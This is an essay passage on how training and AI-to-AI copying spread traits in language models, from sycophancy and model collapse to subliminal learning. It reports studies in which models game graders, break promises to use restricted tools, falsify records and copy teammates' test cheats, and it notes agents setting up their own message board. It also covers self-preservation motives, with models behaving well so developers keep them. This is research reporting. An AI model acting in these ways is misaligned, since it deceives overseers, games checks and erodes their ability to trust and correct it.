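A trait can spread even if raters don't care about it, as long as it tends to occur in answers they like. If the accurate answers happen to be long, rewarding accuracy will make answers longer. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives the Price equation for this kind of training and compares the effect to a Soviet breeding experiment. The breeders selected foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats.

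In one experiment, a model with half a billion weights answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint such as "Another person suggested D", and was rewarded only for correct answers. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right a quarter of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, it ignored them.

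Soubki and colleagues call this sycophancy, though the AI had also correctly learned that the hints were better than guesses. It resembles the copiers in Rogers' model, who do well only while the people they copy are right. The sum of the covariances over training matched the measured change to within about 3 percentage points. This confirms that the accounting works, but it isn't a forecast, because each step's covariance can only be calculated using the model from after that step.

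*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to a forecast, with an equation that predicts how fast a behaviour will spread from how common it is after supervised fine-tuning and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. The same approach, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The developers used such predictions to find filters and changes to the reward that would suppress unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting.

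### Approval and teaching

RLHF resembles the way people train one another by approval and disapproval, since the learner acts first and the feedback affects what it does next. Supervised fine-tuning is more like teaching by demonstration, which can introduce behavior the learner would never have tried.

Approval affects a child because the child wants it, perhaps through the kind of circuit that Byrnes proposes. A training step changes a network's weights whether or not the network has anything like a wish for approval. Children can also dismiss somebody's opinion. Meera might have ignored a scolding from an aunt she disliked, but a network in training can't discount a low score because of who gave it.

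Punishment is also easier for raters than for people in real communities, who let many offences pass because scolding a neighbour risks a quarrel. A rater can reject hundreds of answers a day without that risk. But a scolding usually comes with a reason, while a comparison shows only which answer the rater preferred. If a rater prefers a review that is both honest and warm, whether the honesty or the warmth made the difference has to be inferred from other comparisons.

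### Whose approval?

The number of raters can be small. Long Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that about 40 contractors supplied the ratings for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, and that they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A village child also learns norms from a few dozen people, but a popular model's behavior affects people far beyond one village.

Training can also exaggerate the raters' majority preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer formal answers to casual ones, and the starting model writes both equally often. Formal answers then get a reward about 0.41 points higher. At β = 1, the trained model writes formal answers 60% of the time, which matches the raters. At β = 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time, because the penalty for departing from the starting model is weaker. Conformist learners also exaggerate majority preferences in human populations,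 but they do so through the way they copy others.

Raters may reward flattery because they enjoy it, or because they don't know enough to see that a confident, agreeable answer is wrong. Flattery can also spread along with correct answers, as the arithmetic experiment showed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model agreed with users too readily. The company said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. It is hard for people to mark down flattery in replies about their own stories and plans.

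Developers can replace many of these human judgements with AI feedback. A model reads two answers and a written principle, then picks the answer that better fits the principle. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in May 2023, which drew on Anthropic's own research, the UN's declaration of human rights and Apple's terms of service. The principles were one input to the training data, so they don't describe exactly how the finished model behaves.

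AI feedback gives more influence to the people who write the principles the AI judge applies. They can tell the judge to mark flattery down even if most users like it. The judging model also has influence, because it decides what "fair" or "harmful" means in each case, using what it learned in training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) points out that popular preference datasets often consist of AI-written answers scored by AI, so they may miss much of the variety in what people value. Developers still use their own judgement when they check the result. According to the RLHF Book, Anthropic's researchers closely monitored how each trait they trained into Claude's character changed its behaviour.

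### Does feedback create conduct or amplify it?

Researchers need to know what was in the pretraining text to see where a trained behaviour comes from, and companies seldom publish that. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, therefore trained small models from scratch on text that included up to three collections of solved maths problems, each with a recognisable format. Two collections used code and one used ordinary language. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school maths problems.

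Within one pass through the problems, a model typically switched to a single format for nearly all its answers. Training amplified a format the model already used, but not always the most common one. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, and training made it switch to the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the model started with a similar mix but switched to the first format instead. That format was less accurate, and the model ended up with a lower score. A larger model, with a billion weights, switched to ordinary language, the format it had used least at the start.

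The ideal formula doesn't predict that a less accurate format will win, because it describes the best possible end point. Real training takes many small steps, each based on a limited sample of answers. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, strategies that a model happens to explore early can gain a growing lead. A larger penalty for moving away from the starting model gives some protection against this. With a larger penalty, one of Zhao and colleagues' models kept writing some solutions in ordinary language and was about as accurate as before.

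Results on maths formats and correctness checks are only indirect evidence about values and human raters. Bhatia and colleagues studied opinions more directly by putting 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, to models with three to eight billion weights at many points during post-training. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the issue, opposed it or was neutral.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly. After training on real conversations with an earlier chatbot, one model became 38 percentage points more likely to give a neutral answer about immigration, and most of that change came in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained instead on a set of AI-written instructions, it became 15 points more likely to answer in support of immigration. Neither data set was meant to teach political views.

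Preference training on two popular data sets then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal, which is a little too strong, because one method raised support for climate action by 27 points. But in most of the comparisons in these data sets, the preferred and rejected answers took a similar position and differed in style or length. If every answer has the same stance, the covariance between stance and reward is zero, so feedback can't select for a stance.

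They then created about 9,500 pairs of answers with opposite stances and always marked the same side as better. Direct preference optimization skips the separate reward model by solving the formula above for r, so that the model's own shift in probabilities serves as the reward. It increased one model's support for immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers supported it. Standard RLHF with a reward model barely changed the same model. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the starting point, and a smaller penalty allowed larger shifts. So feedback can change a model's expressed values, but only if the compared answers differ in those values and the penalty is small enough to allow the change.

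In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers aimed feedback at particular traits. They wrote realistic conversations that put traits such as honesty and openness to correction under pressure. For example, a user might want a scientific conclusion stated with more certainty than the evidence allows. They mixed a small amount of this material into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning and compared the resulting model with one that had the same starting point and amount of training.

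The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of behaviours such as deception, cheating and giving harmful advice. When the added conversations were only about health, the model also improved on tests unrelated to health. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad medical advice makes a model malicious in general. Prompts telling the model to play a harmful character were also less likely to make it behave badly, while helpful instructions worked as well as before.

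It also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but the comparison was with a model that had received no reinforcement learning, so the extra resistance may come from reinforcement learning in general. A more serious problem is that we can't tell from the 44 improvements whether the model learned to be honest or learned what graders like, since either would raise its scores on these tests.

### Pleasing the grader

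*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell reward-seeking models from honest ones. The researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader (any process that scores its output) rewards. Normally the grader and the developers want the same thing, so a reward-seeking model looks just like an honest one. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

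Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The models came from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 that rewarded ability and included no safety training. Late in the run, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 87% of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty did so 9% of the time. Early in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%.

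The same trend appeared with preferences that have no moral content, such as which of two equivalent ways of writing a loop the grader liked. The growth in sensitivity was mostly specific to graders. The later models' sensitivity to conflicts between users, developers and an invented EU law changed comparatively little, though it should also have grown if the gap had widened simply because more capable models absorb more from the documents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the team's shorter account, reports a similar result in a test where a model could falsify records to avoid bad consequences.

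The trend may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 probably received much less reinforcement learning than o3, so both results could be right.

Reward-seeking might spread because it works on almost every kind of task. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 rounds on one kind of task, and a trick specific to that task earns the reward. Training can then strengthen the trick 1,000 times. If the 1,000 rounds are instead split evenly across 100 kinds of task, training can strengthen each specific trick only ten times, but a habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn rewards in all 1,000 rounds.

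Teun van der Weij and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the separate pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* also predicts that reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the tasks are varied enough.

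This result is a problem for developers because varied training is also the usual way to correct a model that learns the wrong lesson. Adding blue doors to the mazes teaches a network that colour doesn't matter, but adding more mazes doesn't penalise a model for having a high score as its goal.

### Characters or strategies?

The AI researcher Sam Marks put forward the persona selection model, which holds that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters, and that post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. On this view, feedback that rewards a single honest answer makes honest characters more likely in general. According to *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety*, the features that make up these characters come between the text a model reads and the words it chooses, so a reward can strengthen a motive along with the answer it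 produced.

This would explain both emergent misalignment and why health conversations made a model more honest about other subjects. It is also fairly reassuring. If the candidates all come from human writing, most of them will have recognisably human motives, and developers only need to select a decent one.

Redwood Research's behavioural selection model allows a wider range of candidates: any pattern of thinking that affects what a model does, even if no character in a book ever thought that way. A pattern spreads to the extent that it produces behaviour that causes training to select it. As in the formula for shares, its starting probability also matters. Three patterns could all produce the same honest answer: caring about honesty, wanting the grader's approval, or wanting developers to keep and release the model. If all three earn the same reward, feedback doesn't favour any of them,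 and their shares stay in the proportions that pretraining gave them.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward is only one of several motives that training could favour in this way, and that the others carry different risks. For example, a model that wants approval for its current answer has little reason to plan ahead, whereas one that wants its developers to keep it in use might behave well for months to achieve that.

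The theories are compatible, since the persona selection model can be read as a claim about the starting shares. They differ most in their implications for long training. If selection is weak, the outcome stays close to the mix of characters learned in pretraining, but if it is strong, a rare pattern that earns slightly more reward can overtake all of them, as flattery did in the story reviews. The evidence from o3 fits strong selection better, though human writing also contains many characters who are motivated by grades.

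### Can rewards wash out imitation?

Byrnes worries about this kind of change. He expects that as companies use more reinforcement learning, it will weaken the human habits models learned by imitation in pretraining and leave something closer to a sociopath who merely knows the norms.

The formula gives the worry some support. Suppose a model takes a dishonest shortcut in 1% of cases, and the shortcut scores one point higher. After training, the model takes it in 2.7% of cases at β = 1 and in 99.6% at β = 0.1. A human habit can therefore survive mild selection against it but almost disappear under strong selection. The result also depends on the shortcut scoring higher, and developers who catch it can lower its score.

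Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* provides the best evidence against Byrnes. It compares the released versions of two Gemini models, which had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with versions given only supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The two sets of models behaved much alike on tests of harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, so reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have made Gemini's behaviour much worse.

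Google DeepMind doesn't claim this holds for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might be ineffective. That wouldn't help Byrnes's argument, because his concern is about rewards for ability. Another reader asked whether the fine-tuning examples included answers from models already following special instructions. If some of those models had been through reinforcement learning, the comparison models could have picked up its effects by imitating their answers.

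The Gemini tests recorded what the models did, while the o3 experiment changed what a model believed about its grader and recorded whether its behavior changed. A model could behave equally well throughout training while its reason for doing so shifted from imitating decent people to pleasing the grader. That shift would matter most when the model isn't being graded. But the o3 run had no safety training, so it shows the effect of rewarding ability alone. Developers can also reward honesty, as OpenAI did in its work on beneficial traits.

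## What happens when AIs learn from other AIs?

A model trained on an earlier model's answers is one link in a chain. Psychologists have long studied such chains in people and call the process iterated learning. Each learner sees what the last one said or did, infers a rule from it, and supplies the examples for the next. In 2007 Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved where these chains end up if all the learners reason the same way.

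### Chains that forget how they began

Suppose a rare verb can have a regular or an irregular past tense, and every child starts out 80% confident that it is regular. Statisticians call this a prior. Speakers follow their own rule 90% of the time and use the other form by mistake the rest of the time. Each child hears the verb once, then becomes the speaker for the next child.

By the usual rule for updating beliefs, a child who hears the regular form should become 97.3% confident in the regular rule (0.72/0.74). One who hears the irregular form should drop to 30.8% (0.08/0.26). The child then adopts a rule at random with those probabilities. A child who learns from an irregular speaker therefore ends up with the regular rule with probability

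0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.37

If the first speaker is irregular, the chance that the current speaker is regular is 37% after one generation, 57% after two and 77% after five, and it settles at 80%. It also settles at 80% if the first speaker is regular, so the long-run chance depends only on the learners' prior. Better evidence slows this down but doesn't change the end point. If each child hears the verb three times, the chance after one generation is 11% instead of 37%.

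This result holds only if all the learners have the same prior, nothing enters the chain from outside, and learners choose between rules in proportion to their confidence. If every child instead adopted the more likely rule, each would believe whatever they had heard, and the two rules would end up equally common. With a prior above 90% for the regular rule, they would all adopt it regardless of what they had heard.

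Nobody in this chain prefers one speaker to another, so all the change comes from transmission, which pulls the chain toward the learners' prior. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites an experiment by Kalish and colleagues in which people learned how one quantity depended on another and passed on what they had learned. Within four generations the chains had settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship they had started with.

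Language models show similar biases even when nobody retrains them. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence, then rephrase the result, and so on for 50 rounds. Given "We begin with a prologue", one model alternated between "begin" and "start". Another alternated between a story that "commences" and a narrative that "begins". These short loops appeared when the models always chose the most probable next word. When they chose with some randomness, they kept producing new sentences for much longer. Because the weights never changed, the experiment shows each model's bias in a single copying step but doesn't test what happens when a new model learns from the copies.

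### Model collapse

Models that learn repeatedly from their own output get worse, a decline researchers call model collapse. Unusual words and ideas disappear first, and the text becomes more uniform. Guo and colleagues used iterated learning to predict which parts of language would disappear first. They expected to lose rare constructions before common ones, and constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, before plain sentence patterns. They also expected irregular verbs to become regular and the spread of word frequencies to narrow.

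Guo and colleagues' most distinctive prediction was that the language would at first express similar meanings in more similar forms, as it became easier to learn, and then lose this order. "Mary gave a book to John" and "The teacher gave a prize to the student", for example, describe similar events and have the same structure. They based the prediction on earlier experiments with people, which had found that a language passed along a chain keeps this kind of order only if its users also have to communicate. If they only have to learn it, it gets simpler until it is useless, since the easiest language to learn has one word for everything.

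The researchers tested this on two models with 7 billion weights. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. Starting from the same original each time gave every learner the same prior, as the theory requires.

By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of constructions had kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Irregular English verb forms had declined by 43%. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" mostly survived to the end. Context-dependent constructions lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for plain sentence patterns.

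The score for systematic structure rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31. Removing noise from human text could have caused the rise, so the researchers repeated the experiment with perfectly regular artificial text. This time the score rose only from 0.52 to 0.54 before falling to 0.33. Such a small rise is weak evidence that self-training adds structure of its own. The later fall is much larger, and both chains ended in nearly the same place, as we would expect from Griffiths and Kalish's result.

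Filtering helped only when it was selective. When the researchers kept a random 70% of the passages, the score still fell to 0.33. When they kept the 70% that a larger model found most useful for answering questions, checking consistency and writing summaries, it was 0.48 after ten generations. This filter acts like listeners who ignore speakers they can't understand. In the Price equation, it adds a selection term that opposes the bias in transmission. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15%, however. The filtering model was also larger than the models that wrote the passages, so it may have added knowledge they lacked.

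AI companies train new models on human text as well as earlier models' output, and they check much of that output. Guo and colleagues cite research in which adding new model output to the old data, instead of replacing that data, prevented collapse. The danger is greatest for anything rare in the data that no filter measures. For example, a filter that selects useful summaries does nothing to preserve a minority dialect or an unusual moral view.

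### A love of cats, passed on in numbers

Filtering works only if the unwanted trait is visible in the text. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a trait had passed between models through text that showed no sign of it, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. After this training, the student was more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans point out that a misaligned disposition can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

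Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. This is probably because a model told to love cats generates slightly different numbers from one that wasn't. If the student starts with the same weights as the teacher, training it to match those numbers can also make it more like the teacher in other ways. A child couldn't learn to love cats from numbers a grandmother wrote down, because no two people start with identical brains.

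The effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied students trained with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Too few or too many added weights weakened the effect, and training all of the model's weights removed it. The effect also depended on the instructions at the top of the conversation. A model called Qwen normally named wolves in 9% of its answers. It was then trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under its usual instructions, which begin "You are Qwen". After that, it named wolves in 50% of its answers under the same instructions, 20% under instructions that called it ChatGPT, and 13% with no instructions. Most of the effect came from what the added weights did when the model processed the word "Qwen".

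This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for one model to shape another, but the paper's title overstates the finding. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works, so Nief and colleagues could study only open models. A developer who trains a new model on answers from a closely related one still can't assume that reading those answers will reveal everything the new model will learn from them.

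### Copying during use

Models can also learn from one another without changes to their weights, by reading what other models have written. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied this with models that are now several generations old. Twelve copies of one model played a game in which each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, half of them could give some of their units to a partner, who received double the amount. Everyone gains if everyone gives, but each player does better by keeping its own units and still receiving gifts. No pair met twice. Givers could see how their partner had last treated another player, and how that other player had behaved before that.

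After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new players read the survivors' strategies, wrote modified versions of their own, and joined the next game. The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times per model. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet grew more generous and much richer in three of the five runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and GPT-4o became steadily stingier. The opening donation in a typical GPT-4o strategy fell from 20% in the first generation to 6% in the tenth. In a typical Claude strategy it rose from 40% to 62%, and the strategy acquired elaborate rules for dealing with stingy partners.

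Small differences at the start seem to have mattered. In the three Claude runs that succeeded, first-generation players gave away at least 50% on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold. When players could also punish a partner by giving up some of their own units to take units away, Claude groups rarely did so and ended up richer, while Gemini players did so in 14% of encounters and ended up poorer.

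Both terms of the Price equation seem to have contributed. The more generous players survived in more generations of the best Claude run than of the best GPT-4o run. New Claude players also tended to be more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o players tended to be less generous. Vallinder and Hughes didn't test the two causes separately. Each of their groups contained only one kind of model, so the experiment can't show what happens when a generous model and a stingy one learn from each other.

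### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026) studied reward hacking, a less desirable habit, in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. AI agents received programming problems with one faulty test, so no correct program could pass every test. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the faulty test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Many could also read a record of their teammates' submissions. The rates below come from several of the 17 experiments, all with the same OpenAI model.

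| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat marked as accepted, then a note that an audit had reversed this | 68% |
| A cheat with no label | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

Even in teams that started with an empty record, with no planted cheats, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

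Vaid compares the agents to people who break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The difference between the labels supports this comparison, since the code was the same. But an agent can also learn from a cheat how to pass a test that honest code always fails, which helps explain why so many agents copied cheats that had been rejected.

In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents (76%) cheated when one of six teammates had cheated and the record had no labels. An agent that copied a teammate at random would have cheated about 17% of the time, and one that favored the majority's behavior would have cheated even less often. Only cheating passed the tests, so the copying looks more like content bias, in which learners choose a behavior for what it does and a single example can be enough to spread it.

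Vaid also linked agents in networks of 256, where each could see six neighbours' unlabelled work. With one planted cheater and no warnings, the share of cheats on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. In smaller teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so if the system had accepted the cheat before the warning.

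The habit didn't always last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The habit seems to persist much better through an agent's memory of a conversation than through written notes.

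Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model, so the ranking may depend on the task. But a model's own tendencies evidently affect what it picks up from others, as they did in the donor game.

Agents can also create their own channel for copying one another. In July 2026, during the events that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found one another and set up a message board. Guilbeault and colleagues describe the agents using the board to do better on tasks that were very hard or impossible.

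### AI in human culture

People read much of what models write, so AI also changes human culture. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues argued in 2023 that AI now takes part in all three processes that make culture evolve: producing variants, passing them on and selecting among them. They called the result machine culture.

The best-known new variant is a move in the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program that had practised against itself, played it as the 37th move of a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol. The program estimated that a human would choose that move once in 10,000 times. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, human players' moves later became more original and better. Not every machine discovery will spread like this. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) used chains of human learners and a simulation, and found that a discovery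 survives only if people can learn it, teach it to others and notice that it works better.

Chatbots pass on culture when they teach or give advice. Recommender systems, the programs that decide what people see online, affect whom they learn from and which songs or opinions become popular. Both can introduce biases of their own. Guilbeault and colleagues cite experiments in which small errors of judgement grew as people kept working with an AI, without realising it had influenced them.

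Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* that people also select AI systems, both by rating answers in training and by using one product instead of another. The selected systems then influence what people want next.

### Does culture still need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that culture has stayed partly favourable to people because it couldn't survive without them. A recipe or a way of settling quarrels spread more easily if it helped the people who used it. Harmful customs spread too, but a custom that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community lost out to others.

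AI could remove that limit. If models write, recommend, summarise and read most stories, a variant can succeed because models can easily understand and reproduce it, even if it doesn't benefit people. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to speed up cultural change. Societies learned to recognise spam and online propaganda slowly, and faster change would give them less time to learn to resist a harmful idea.

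Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and those texts became training data. Later models from other companies could take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say that Sydney did little harm. It also spread because people found it fascinating, so it depended on people as well as machines. Vaid's networks are a purer case of AIs learning from other AIs, since the cheat passed from agent to agent with no human reader, although it succeeded only because people had written a faulty test.

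Competition between communities, the old limit on bad customs, was weaker than the argument needs. It takes generations to eliminate a bad custom, and it hasn't stopped small families from spreading across most of the world. Hanson thinks this kind of selection had nearly stopped working before AI arrived. In everyday life, culture probably suits people mainly because they keep choosing what they like and dropping what they don't. AI doesn't end that choice as long as people are the customers. Companies now usually adjust their chatbots to keep Sydney from reappearing, which is selection by people in Han and colleagues' sense.

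Kulveit and colleagues can answer this because their argument covers the economy as well as culture. Customers have influence because they have money, and most of them earn it by working. If AI did most of the work, people's tastes would have less influence unless governments or owners shared out the income. Experiments on how text spreads can't settle this forecast, because it is about wages and politics.

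Another objection is that machine culture wouldn't be alien, because models learned their expectations from human writing. Vallinder and Hughes cite a study in which models that retold stories favoured the same kinds of content as people do, such as social and negative information. By Griffiths and Kalish's reasoning, a chain of such models should drift towards recognisably human content. This is somewhat reassuring, but a preference for negative information isn't the human trait most worth preserving. The chains of models trained on their own output also lost rare and context-dependent language first, even though they started from human text.

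Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that a culture made mostly by machines must be bad for people. In their milder scenario, human art flourishes more than ever but has less and less influence on the direction of society. They compare this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than their ancestors did, though other people govern the country.
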